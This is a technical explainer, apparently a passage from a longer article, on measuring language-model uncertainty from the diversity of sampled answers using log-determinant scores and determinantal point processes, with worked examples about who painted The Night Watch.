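# Measuring a language model's uncertainty from the diversity of its sampled answers with determinantal point processes

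## Why several sampled answers can show that a model is unsure

Log-determinant scores estimate how likely a language model's answer to a question is to be wrong. To compute a score, a program turns several of the model's answers to the same question into vectors and calculates a number that grows as the vectors spread apart. These scores are closely related to determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour diverse subsets of a collection.

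Three scores matter most: *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed EigenScore, *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed the score of that name, and *UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) proposed the one that explicitly draws on determinantal point processes. EigenScore and Semantic Volume were developed mainly for text-only models, while the main tests of UMPIRE use models that also take images, audio or video. All three scores rely only on the model's own answers, without consulting outside sources.

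### How a model draws an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. Given the question and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

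P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.9 has probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A setting called temperature controls how random the picking is. Near zero, the software picks the most likely token almost every time; at 1, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Early picks matter a great deal because every later token depends on them. For example, "Hals" is very likely to follow "Frans".

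Suppose someone asks a model ten times who painted *The Night Watch* (it was Rembrandt). Here are three invented sets of ten sampled answers:

| Pattern | The ten answers |
|---|---|
| Same words | "Rembrandt" ten times |
| Same meaning, different words | "Rembrandt" four times, "It was Rembrandt" three times, "Rembrandt van Rijn" twice, "The painter was Rembrandt" once |
| Different meanings | "Rembrandt" three times, "Frans Hals" three times, "Vermeer" twice, "Jan Steen" once, "Rubens" once |

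Counting distinct strings would be a poor way to detect uncertainty. The reworded set has four distinct strings and the set with different painters has five, but only the second gives reason to think the model is unsure.

All three patterns occur in practice. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from Llama 2 Chat 70B, an open model from Meta. When asked which country has fado as its national music, the model answered "Portugal" in nearly identical sentences. When asked which construction sector covers refineries and mills, it answered the industrial sector in varying words. When asked what the stard10 protein does, it named cell migration, meiotic recombination and lipid metabolism in different answers.

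Whether two answers mean the same thing is sometimes a judgement call. When asked when BSkyB's digital service launched, a model gave 1998 in some answers and 1 October 1998 in others. Farquhar and colleagues' method treated these as different meanings, so it raised a false alarm.

### What scatter can and cannot reveal

All these scores rest on the assumption that a model's sampled answers vary when it hasn't learned the correct one. For example, a model that has firmly learned that Rembrandt painted *The Night Watch* gives his name nearly all the probability, while a model that hasn't may spread the probability over several Dutch painters who would fit the sentence, so that repeated samples name different painters.

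Sampled answers can also vary because the question is ambiguous. Li and colleagues give the example "Who played Spiderman?", which has several correct answers depending on the film. A model could have learned all of them and still give different ones from sample to sample. The right response is to ask the user which film they mean, but a high score alone doesn't show whether the question is ambiguous or the model hasn't learned the answer.

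Differences among sampled answers can expose one kind of error, confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes answers KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes KRAS G12D (incorrect), even though only the random draw differs.

However, a model that has absorbed a common misconception may give the same wrong answer all ten times. Ten copies of "Frans Hals" agree with one another exactly as well as ten copies of "Rembrandt" do, so a score computed only from how the answers differ would be the same for both sets. Drawing more answers doesn't help. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that extra sampling may reduce random variation but leave a shared systematic error unchanged. Lau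 and colleagues exclude repeated errors from what UMPIRE is meant to detect, and Li and colleagues likewise exclude confident errors.

This is a serious gap, and bigger models may not close it. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that repeated errors stay about as frequent or become slightly more frequent as models grow. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that switching on a model's reasoning mode makes its wrong answers coincide more often.

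### Turning meaning into geometry

To measure how much answers differ in meaning, a program needs a way to compare sentences, such as by comparing their embeddings. An embedding is a vector, usually of hundreds or thousands of numbers, that a neural network produces to represent a piece of text. Training tends to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

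cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bars stand for length. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle. With only two numbers per vector, "Rembrandt" might be (1, 0), "It was Rembrandt" (0.96, 0.28) and "Frans Hals" (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine equals the inner product, which is 0.96 for the two Rembrandt answers and 0.6 for "Rembrandt" and "Frans Hals".

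In real embeddings, contradictory answers can lie close together. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) rewrote correct answers so that only the key fact changed. A general-purpose embedding model gave these contradictory pairs an average cosine similarity of 0.91, because the two answers in each pair shared a topic and most of their wording. A score computed from embeddings may therefore have to detect a disagreement that appears only as a small difference in angle.

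### What access each method needs

Black-box methods need only the text of the answers, so they work on any model that a user can query. White-box methods need the model's internals, such as its hidden states, the vectors it computes on the way to each token. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) adds a gray-box level between these, for services that provide token probabilities or a few other signals but not the full internals.

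Semantic Volume is a black-box method because it uses a separate embedding model to process the answers. EigenScore is white-box because it takes its vectors from the hidden states of the model that wrote the answers, so it cannot be used with many commercial services. Kang and colleagues could test EigenScore on the open Llama 3 8B but not on GPT-4o-mini, which is available only through an interface.

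UMPIRE is also white-box, since it needs both internal vectors and probabilities. Lau and colleagues worked around this for GPT-4o by running its answers through a smaller open model, LLaVA-v1.5-13b, and taking the vectors and probabilities from there. But the probabilities then come from the smaller model, which may give high probability to quite different answers.

### How researchers judge a score

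*Position (2026)*, which argues that uncertainty scoring is just unsupervised clustering, points out that a model's uncertainty has no ground truth of its own, so researchers use correctness as a stand-in. A good score should be high where the model is wrong and low where it is right.

Researchers usually grade a separate answer for correctness rather than one of the varied samples. Farquhar and colleagues drew one extra answer at a temperature of 0.1, as an estimate of the model's best attempt, and checked if the variation among the others predicted whether it was correct. Lau and colleagues did much the same at a temperature of 0.01.

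That answer is hard to mark correctly. Exact match accepts only the reference wording. ROUGE-L is more lenient. It finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, then takes the harmonic mean of the share of the answer and the share of the reference that this sequence covers. If the reference is "Rembrandt" and the model writes "The painter was Rembrandt", the overlap covers a quarter of the answer and all of the reference, so the score is 0.4. This correct answer fails the cut-off of 0.5 that Chen and colleagues used in their main experiments, but passes the cut-off of 0.3 that Li and colleagues used. ROUGE-L can also accept a wrong answer. If the reference is "The painter was Rembrandt", the answer "The painter was Vermeer" scores 0.75 and passes both cut-offs.

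A third option is a judge model, a language model that receives the question, the reference and the answer and returns a verdict. It handles paraphrase better but has its own biases. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Judge models appeared in 38.8% of them, word-overlap measures in 28.3%, exact or fuzzy matching in 20.9% and human labels in only 9% (some papers used more than one method). Of the 61 papers with automated labels, only 14 checked them against human judgement, even though labelling errors can change which uncertainty score performs best.

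With labels in hand, about 60% of the surveyed papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple reading: the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Take five questions:

| Question | Uncertainty score | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.7 | right |
| C | 0.6 | wrong |
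| D | 0.4 | right |
| E | 0.1 | right |

Two wrong answers (A and C) and three right ones (B, D and E) make six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. A scores higher than B, D and E, so three pairs are in the correct order. C scores higher than D and E but lower than B, so two more are correct. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

There is decent evidence that variation among sampled answers carries information that a single answer lacks. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So (2026)* compared warning signals that take little compute on a deployed on-device language model. Agreement among five samples had a higher AUROC than the best single-answer signal, by 0.194 on trivia questions and 0.108 on school mathematics problems.

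AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score in the table by ten leaves it at 0.83, although question A's score falls to 0.09. Reading the score as a probability of error therefore requires checking the calibration error (ECE) as well. ECE groups the questions into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the actual error rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of questions. With two bins split at 0.5, questions A, B and C have an average score of 0.73 and an error rate of 0.67, while D and E have an average score of 0.25 and no errors. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.25, or about 0.14. After the division by ten, it rises to about 0.35.

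A useless score can still be well calibrated. If all five questions get a score of 0.4, the overall error rate, the calibration error is zero but the AUROC is 0.5. A raw log-determinant isn't a probability and is often negative, so it needs to be rescaled to the range from 0 to 1 before calibration error is meaningful.

In selective answering, which is closer to what a user would do with the score, the model answers the questions with low uncertainty and the rest go to a person or a stronger model. In the table, the model gets 60% right when it answers all five questions. If question A is passed on, it gets 75% of the remaining four right. Passing on B as well lowers this to 67%, because the model's answer to B was correct. Passing on C too raises it to 100%, but the model then answers only two of the five questions. Farquhar and colleagues summarize the resulting accuracy curve by the area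 under it (AURAC), which also depends on how accurate the model is when it answers every question.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs (2026)* argues that an uncertainty score can have a good AUROC and still be unreliable at strict safety thresholds. AUROC averages over all pairs of correct and wrong answers, whereas reliability at a strict threshold depends on the few wrong answers with very low scores. Errors that the model repeats across samples get such scores.

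### The steps the scores share

Hoche and colleagues describe methods of this kind as having two parts. One compares each pair of answers, and the other combines all the comparisons into a single number. The full procedure for log-determinant scores is as follows.

1. Sample k answers to the same question from the model.
2. Embed each answer as a vector, using either the model's own hidden states or a separate embedding model.
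3. Build the similarity matrix, a k by k table with the inner product of every pair of vectors.
4. Take the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, a number that is larger when the vectors point in more varied directions. UMPIRE also adds a term for the probabilities that the model gave its answers.
5. Set a threshold, and treat any question that scores above it as uncertain.

Li and colleagues tuned the threshold on 100 labelled examples and suggest using the median score when there are no labels. But a median threshold flags about half of all questions, whether the model gets 5% or 50% of them wrong.

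## How a determinant measures the diversity of a set

The fourth step of the procedure computes the determinant of the similarity matrix. When a matrix contains the inner products of a set of vectors, its determinant equals the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are those vectors. The box is nearly flat when the answers' vectors point in almost the same direction, and its volume grows as their directions spread apart.

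### From area to volume

Take two answers whose vectors have length 1 and cosine ρ. Their similarity matrix has 1 in both diagonal places, because each vector has an inner product of 1 with itself, and ρ in the other two places. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two:

det = 1 × 1 − ρ × ρ = 1 − ρ²

The two vectors form the sides of a parallelogram. Its base has length 1, and its height is the length of the second vector's component perpendicular to the first, which is √(1 − ρ²) by Pythagoras. The area is therefore also √(1 − ρ²), and the determinant is the square of the area, 1 − ρ².

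In the earlier example, "Rembrandt" was (1, 0), "It was Rembrandt" was (0.96, 0.28) and "Frans Hals" was (0.6, 0.8). "Frans Hals" is 0.8 above the line through "Rembrandt", so the determinant for that pair is 0.8² = 0.64. "It was Rembrandt" is only 0.28 above the line, so its determinant with "Rembrandt" is 0.28², or about 0.08.

A third vector turns the parallelogram into a box, whose volume is the area of the base times the height of the third vector above it. Each added vector multiplies the determinant by the square of its height above the space that the earlier vectors span. If an answer's vector is a linear combination of the earlier ones, that height is zero, and so is the determinant.

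Three different answers can therefore have a determinant of zero. The three example vectors have only two numbers each, so they all lie in one plane and the box has no height. The general formula for three unit vectors confirms it:

det = 1 + 2ρ₁₂ρ₁₃ρ₂₃ − ρ₁₂² − ρ₁₃² − ρ₂₃²

With cosines of 0.96, 0.6 and 0.8, the determinant is exactly zero. To avoid this, Lau and colleagues require the vectors to have more entries than there are answers. Real embeddings easily meet this requirement for ten answers.

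If every pair among k answers has the same cosine ρ, the determinant has a simple form:

det = (1 − ρ)^(k−1) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Cosine between every pair | 2 answers | 3 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.011 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.028 | 0.000000009 |

For unit vectors, the determinant is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when all the vectors are at right angles to each other. Otherwise, it shrinks very quickly as answers are added. This is one reason to work with its logarithm, which turns the tiny numbers in the last column into manageable negative ones.

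### The same number from eigenvalues

A second way to compute the determinant makes the behaviour of the scores easier to predict. For a similarity matrix of k answers there are k directions, all at right angles to one another, along which multiplying by the matrix only stretches or shrinks a vector. The stretching factors are the eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₖ, and the determinant is their product:

det = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₖ

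The eigenvalues also add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is k when all the vectors have length 1. Diversity then depends on how evenly this fixed total is divided among the eigenvalues. Ten answers whose vectors are at right angles to one another have ten eigenvalues of 1, whose product is 1, while ten identical answers have one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of 0, whose product is 0.

When all the cosines equal ρ, one eigenvalue is 1 + (k − 1)ρ and the other k − 1 are all 1 − ρ, which gives the formula above. For three answers with cosines of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The large one reflects what the answers have in common and the small ones how they differ.

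The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues. Small eigenvalues dominate this sum. With natural logarithms, an eigenvalue of 10 contributes 2.3, while one of 0.01 contributes −4.6 and one of 0.0001, −9.2. A log-determinant score is therefore most sensitive to the directions in which the answers barely differ.

An eigenvalue of zero breaks the calculation altogether, because its logarithm is minus infinity. This happens whenever the model gives the same string twice, which is routine for short answers. The remedy is jitter, a number ε added to each diagonal entry of the matrix, which raises every eigenvalue by ε. The volume term of UMPIRE is

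U = (1/2k) × log det(L + εI) = (1/2k) × [log(λ₁ + ε) + … + log(λₖ + ε)]

where L is the similarity matrix and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The factor of one half converts squared volume into volume, and dividing by k gives an average per answer.

Calculating the determinant takes little computation. Lau and colleagues use Cholesky decomposition, a standard method whose number of steps grows with the cube of k, the number of answers. Ten answers take at most about a thousand arithmetic steps, far fewer than a language model needs to produce a single token.

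### Determinantal point processes

The determinant became a standard measure of diversity in machine learning through determinantal point processes (DPPs). The physicist Odile Macchi introduced DPPs in 1975 to model fermions, particles such as electrons that cannot share a quantum state and so tend to stay apart. *Determinantal point processes for machine learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) brought the theory to a wider audience and applied it to tasks such as choosing varied search results and building timelines of news stories.

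A DPP assigns a probability to every subset of a collection of items, including the empty set and the whole collection. In the form most useful for data, the probability of a subset S is

P(S) = det(L_S) / det(L + I)

L is the similarity matrix of the whole collection, and L_S contains only the rows and columns of L for the items in S. For the empty set, det(L_S) is 1 by convention. The denominator equals the sum of det(L_S) over all subsets, so the probabilities add up to 1.

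The three example answers have eight subsets:

| Subset | Determinant | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 1 | 19.7% |
| Any one answer (three subsets) | 1 each | 19.7% each |
| "Rembrandt", "It was Rembrandt" | 0.078 | 1.5% |
| "It was Rembrandt", "Frans Hals" | 0.36 | 7.1% |
| "Rembrandt", "Frans Hals" | 0.64 | 12.6% |
| All three | 0 | 0% |

Adding the relevant rows shows that "Rembrandt" appears in 33.8% of random draws from this DPP and "It was Rembrandt" in 28.3%. If the two appeared independently, they would appear together in 9.6% of draws. They appear together in only 1.5% because they are so similar.

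As Kulesza and Taskar's *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) explains, a DPP can make two items less likely to appear together than if they were chosen independently, but never more likely. Similarities must also be consistent with one another. If two answers each have a cosine of 0.95 with a third, their own cosine must be at least 0.805. A vague answer such as "a Dutch master" therefore can't be very close to both "Rembrandt" and "Frans Hals" unless those two are also fairly close.

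So far, every item has had a vector of length 1. Kulesza and Taskar also let items differ in quality by giving each a positive number q, which sets the length of its vector:

L_ij = q_i (φ_i · φ_j) q_j

Here φ_i is the unit vector for item i, so the direction represents meaning and the length represents quality. The determinant then splits into two factors:

det(L_S) = (product of q_i² over the items in S) × det(similarities within S)

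Doubling one item's quality quadruples the determinant of every set that contains it. Kulesza and Taskar used this to summarise news articles, where each chosen sentence should be relevant but no two should repeat each other. They put relevance into the quality factor, and repetition lowered the diversity factor.

This split is why the embeddings must have length 1. An embedding model may produce longer vectors for some texts than for others, and *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) warns that this length would get mixed up with quality. An answer with a longer vector could then raise the determinant without differing more from the rest.

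Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes it easy to weight one part against the other. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Demonstration Annotation for In-Context Learning via Language Model-Based Determinantal Point Process*, did this to choose which examples people should label for use in a model's prompt. They gave each example a quality of exp(αr), where r is higher for text that the model finds more predictable and α is a weight. The logarithm of the determinant is then

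2α × (sum of r over the set) + log det(similarities)

In one comparison using the language model GPT-J, a mixture of the two terms gave higher accuracy than either term alone on all five datasets, though on two of them the gain over the better term was less than half a percentage point. UMPIRE has the same exponential form, but its quality term represents the model's uncertainty about each answer.

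### What the uncertainty scores borrow

A DPP is normally used to choose a subset, but computing a log-determinant score involves no selection, because all k sampled answers go into the matrix. The score is the logarithm of that matrix's determinant. Wang and colleagues call it an unnormalised log-probability, meaning the logarithm of the numerator in the DPP formula, without the denominator.

Without the denominator, the score isn't a probability. Treating the k answers as the entire collection would restore the denominator, which would be 1,024 for ten answers at right angles and 11 for ten identical ones. This would change the scale of the scores and could change how some questions rank, but answers at right angles would still get the highest possible score and identical answers the lowest.

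A more natural collection would be every answer the model could write. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* defines a DPP over such a collection to draw varied sets of texts, but exact calculation over all possible strings is infeasible, so the method uses a finite pool of candidates. It also fixes the number of texts in a set, so the probabilities compare only sets of equal size. An uncertainty score that always uses the same k likewise compares sets of equal size, but its sets come from different questions.

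Most users of DPPs want a large determinant because they want variety. In an uncertainty score, a large determinant is a sign that the model may be wrong. The theory of DPPs doesn't guarantee that this sign is reliable, because it describes sets drawn by a DPP, whereas these answers are drawn independently from a language model. Only tests on real questions can show whether a large determinant correlates with errors.

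### Why not just average the distances?

A simpler measure of spread is the average distance between pairs of answers, where distance is one minus cosine similarity. This average can be misleading when the answers form clusters.

Two sets of four answers can have the same average distance but very different determinants. In the first set, the answers form two pairs. The cosine within each pair is 0.99, and answers from different pairs are at right angles. Four of the six distances are 1 and two are 0.01, so the average is 0.67. In the second set, all the answers have a cosine of 0.33 with one another, so the average distance is also 0.67. The determinant is 0.0004 for the first set and 0.60 for the second. In the first set, the second member of each pair has almost no height above the first, which makes the box nearly flat however far apart the pairs are.

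The determinant also detects when vectors lack independent directions, which individual pairwise distances can miss. Three vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another have cosines of −0.5, so every pair has a cosine distance of 1.5, compared with 1 for vectors at right angles. Yet the determinant of their matrix of cosines is zero, because the three vectors span only two dimensions.

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* to justify training models with a determinant. Their method rewards a model for good responses and for sets of responses with a large determinant. They credit the point about clusters to Parker-Holder and colleagues (2020).

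They illustrated this with a small experiment, training three versions of a model to recommend a city to visit with a short reason, then drawing 100 answers from each. The version trained only for quality kept recommending the same city. The version trained with average distance mostly alternated between two major cities, as the argument predicts, since two far-apart clusters are enough to produce a large average. The version trained with the determinant recommended the widest range of cities. This is a toy task with one prompt, but it shows that a model can learn to produce a large average distance without giving varied answers.

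However, this property can be a drawback when measuring uncertainty. A model that answers "Rembrandt" five times and "Frans Hals" five times is plainly unsure, but the determinant is near zero because its answers form two tight clusters, even though the clusters are far apart. A low score makes more sense for a travel assistant that offers only two cities, since its suggestions lack variety. There is also less reason to worry that a model will exploit average distance when measuring uncertainty, because no model is being trained to raise the score.

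### Ten answers about one painting

Suppose again that we ask a model ten times who painted *The Night Watch*. The figures below are hand calculations from the formula for U on invented vectors, not measurements from a model. Identical strings share one vector, and answers that name different painters have vectors at right angles. The vectors for different wordings of the same answer have a cosine of 0.99.

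Under these assumptions the eigenvalues are easy to find when the strings name different painters. Each distinct string contributes one eigenvalue equal to the number of times it appears, and all the others are zero. For nine "Rembrandt" and one "Frans Hals", they are 9, 1 and eight zeros. With ε = 0.00000001 (10⁻⁸), each zero contributes log ε, or −18.42, so

U = (log 9 + log 1 + 8 × −18.42) / 20 = −7.26

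The table gives U for seven sets of answers and three values of ε, along with the average distance between two answers in a set. A higher number is supposed to mean more uncertainty.

| Ten sampled answers | U, ε = 10⁻⁸ | U, ε = 0.1 | U, ε = 1 | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One string, ten times | −8.17 | −0.92 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Two painters, 9–1 | −7.26 | −0.81 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Two painters, 5–5 | −7.21 | −0.76 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
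| One painter in four wordings, 4–3–2–1 | −5.99 | −0.89 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Five painters, 3–3–2–1–1 | −4.46 | −0.42 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| One painter in ten wordings | −1.96 | −0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Ten painters | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

With the smallest jitter, U depends almost entirely on the number of distinct strings. Going from one string to two replaces a −18.42 in the sum with a number near zero, which raises U by about 0.9. A 9–1 split and a 5–5 split between two strings differ in U by only 0.05, although the first suggests that the model gives one painter most of the probability and the second that it gives two painters roughly equal probability. Entropy, which other methods use to score the same answers, does depend on how often each string appears.

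The score depends much more than it should on how the answers are worded. Ten paraphrases of "Rembrandt" score −1.96, far above the −7.21 for contradictory answers naming two painters, and even above the set with five different painters. Each paraphrase is a new string with a slightly different vector, so the nine small eigenvalues are 0.01 instead of zero. The paraphrases have a cosine of 0.99, but 0.01 is still a million times larger than 10⁻⁸, and the logarithm turns that ratio into a large difference in score.

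The set with four wordings has the same counts as the earlier "same meaning, different words" pattern. It scores −5.99, so it too looks more uncertain than the 5–5 contradiction. Average distance ranks them correctly, with both sets of paraphrases near zero and the contradiction at 0.56.

The comparison puts the determinant at a disadvantage by setting exact repetition against varied wording. Suppose instead that the wording varies in every set, and that contradictory answers have a cosine of 0.91, the average in Hoche and colleagues' test. Five phrasings of "Rembrandt" and five of "Frans Hals" then score −1.77, which is correctly higher than the −1.96 for ten phrasings of "Rembrandt" alone. The ranking can go wrong when a program compares questions that differ in how often the model repeats itself word for word. Questions with one-word answers will tend to have many exact repeats, while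 questions that call for a full sentence may have none.

### How jitter sets the smallest difference that counts

As the table shows, jitter determines which differences between answers affect the score. It is also a numerical safeguard, which is how it is usually presented. Lau and colleagues add it for stability and to avoid a determinant of zero.

Each eigenvalue λ enters the score as log(λ + ε), so the jitter ε has almost no effect when λ is much larger than ε. When λ is much smaller, the score is almost the same as if the answers did not differ in that direction at all. A paraphrase's eigenvalue of 0.01 therefore counts as a real difference when ε = 10⁻⁸ but has little effect on the score when ε = 0.1. With ε = 0.1, the ten paraphrases score −0.88, below the 5–5 contradiction's −0.76, as they should. For these two sets, the order reverses when ε is about 0.012, close to the paraphrases'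 eigenvalue of 0.01.

The jitter ε also sets the lowest value of U. For ten identical answers, U is −8.17 with the smallest jitter and −0.92 with ε = 0.1, while the highest value stays near zero in both cases. Two programs that use different values of ε can therefore give very different scores to the same answers, and a threshold tuned for one would not work for the other.

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues went further and added the whole identity matrix (ε = 1), because near-zero determinants had produced huge negative logarithms that made their training unstable. With the identity matrix added, the log-determinant stays between zero and k. det(L + I) is also the denominator of the DPP formula. It sums the determinants of every subset of the answers, so when the answers form two tight clusters, each pair with one answer from each cluster still adds to the total.

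The larger value, ε = 1, makes U reflect how often each string occurs as well. In the table, U then rises by 0.03 from one string to a 9–1 split and by another 0.03 from 9–1 to 5–5. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the first increase is about eighteen times as large as the second.

But a large jitter can also hide real disagreements. The table assumes that different painters are at right angles, which makes disagreements easier to detect. If the cosine between them is 0.91 instead, the second eigenvalue of a 9–1 split falls from 1 to only 0.16. With ε = 0.1, the split then scores −0.874 and ten harmless paraphrases score −0.878. With ε = 1, the split scores 0.126 and the paraphrases score 0.124.

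A 5–5 split is easier to detect because five answers on each side reinforce the difference. Its second eigenvalue is 0.45, and with a jitter of ε = 0.1 it scores −0.84. A suitable ε can therefore separate an even split from paraphrases, at least if the paraphrases have a similarity as high as 0.99. It helps little in detecting a single dissenting answer, and if rewording an answer moves its vector as far as naming a different painter does, no value of ε will distinguish the two.

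## Drawing the answers and turning them into vectors

The example of ten answers about one painting used invented counts and invented vectors. In a real system, the sampling settings determine how often each answer appears, and the embedding determines the angles between answers. The three main scores differ at both stages:

| Score | Sampling temperature | Vector for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.5 | Hidden state of the last token, at a middle layer of the answering model |
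| Semantic Volume | 1 | Output of a separate sentence-embedding model |
| UMPIRE | 1 | Hidden state of the end-of-answer token, at the last layer of the answering model |

### Temperature and truncation

Suppose the answer is a single token, and the model gives "Rembrandt" a probability of 0.8 and "Vermeer" 0.2. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

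new probability of token i = p_i^(1/T) / (sum of p_j^(1/T) over all tokens j)

At a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities are squared, giving 0.64 and 0.04, or 0.94 and 0.06 after rescaling. At a temperature of 2 the formula takes square roots, and the result is 0.67 and 0.33. An answer with probability p appears at least once in k independent draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so temperature has a large effect on whether "Vermeer" turns up at all:

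| Temperature | Probability of "Vermeer" | At least once in 5 draws | At least once in 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

With a very small jitter, a single different answer raises U almost as much as an even split does. At a temperature of 0.5, all ten sampled answers are "Rembrandt" about 55% of the time, which gives the question the lowest possible score. At a temperature of 1, this happens about 11% of the time, even though the model and its knowledge are the same.

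Truncation can remove the minority answer. Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least p and discards the rest. With p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "Rembrandt" alone reaches only 0.8, so "Vermeer" stays. But software usually applies the temperature before truncating. At a temperature of 0.5, "Rembrandt" reaches 0.94, so "Vermeer" is discarded and can't be sampled. For EigenScore, Chen and colleagues used a milder cut-off of p = 0.99, together with a top-k limit that kept only the five most likely tokens at each step.

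High temperatures cause the opposite problem, because a real vocabulary has a long tail of unlikely tokens. If the best next token has probability 0.9 and a hundred bad ones have 0.001 each, a temperature of 2 lowers the best token's probability to 0.23 and gives the bad ones the other 0.77. Answers then vary even on questions the model can answer well, so their diversity is no longer informative about the model's uncertainty.

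### Which temperature works best

These two effects suggest that an intermediate temperature is best, and the experiments mostly support this. Lau and colleagues varied the sampling temperature from 0.25 to 2 on 3,000 questions about images, and most of the methods they compared with UMPIRE did best near 1. Chen and colleagues found that EigenScore's performance on text questions dropped sharply above 1, and they recommend a temperature between 0.1 and 1.

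In other results, the effect of temperature depends on the uncertainty score and the task. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) proposes a new score and compares it with semantic entropy (the entropy of the answers after grouping them by meaning) at four temperatures. On one measure, the performance of semantic entropy rose steadily from 0.548 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.773 at 1.4, while that of the new score stayed between 0.754 and 0.800. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, raised the temperature from 1 to 2 for Llama 3 8B. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.68 to 0.72 on questions about short stories but fell from 0.79 to 0.70 on trivia.

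Sampling at a low temperature can make errors harder to detect. In tests on Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 increased the number of wrong answers that looked certain under semantic entropy.

A developer can fit the temperature to data. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) chose the single temperature that best matched the model's token probabilities to reference answers on a calibration set. They then grouped sampled answers by meaning and measured the model's confidence in each group. On short questions, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the fitted temperature improved calibration and separated right from wrong answers better than fixed temperatures did. It also beat a method that predicts a separate temperature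 for every token, and they think that method overfits to filler words. They didn't test a determinant, and fitting the temperature requires labelled examples and access to token probabilities, but it's sensible to try before relying on a default.

Lau and colleagues note that a system can score samples drawn at a high temperature and still use a low temperature for the answer it shows the user.

### Why the draws should be independent

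In ordinary sampling, the model generates each answer from the question alone, so no answer influences another. The share of "Vermeer" answers therefore estimates the model's probability of answering "Vermeer" at that temperature.

UMPIRE's probability term relies on this. It averages one minus the model's probability for each sampled answer, which estimates the chance that two independently sampled answers differ. In the example, that chance is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If a different sampling procedure produced the two painters equally often, the average would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, even though the model's probabilities hadn't changed.

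Giving up independence makes it easy to get more varied answers. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025) compared independent sampling with asking for several candidates in one pass, and with asking for them one at a time while showing the model its earlier ones. Both alternatives gave more diverse answers of comparable quality. This helps with brainstorming but not with measuring uncertainty. A model that is sure the answer is Rembrandt may still list ten painters if the prompt asks for ten candidates, and the determinant would then mostly measure how closely it followed the prompt.

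### Steering answers apart and correcting for it

Independent sampling is wasteful, though, because a repeated answer takes as much computation to generate as a new one. Park and Cho asked Llama 3 8B to name one way to measure the Hubble constant, the expansion rate of the universe. Eight independent answers covered only two methods, and six of the eight answers used the same kind of supernova.

Their remedy is to push each new answer away from the earlier ones during generation. At every step, the sampler lowers the log-probability of a candidate token according to how similar the answer so far would be to its closest predecessor:

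log q(token) = log p(token) − λ × (similarity to the closest earlier answer)

The sampler then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Here p is the model's own probability, q is the steered one, and λ sets the strength of the steering. The similarity comes from a natural language inference model, a smaller network that estimates whether one text follows from another. Park and Cho average its estimates in both directions. They retrained about 0.3% of its parameters so that it would work on unfinished sentences. λ starts at zero and rises when the similarity exceeds a target of 0.3.

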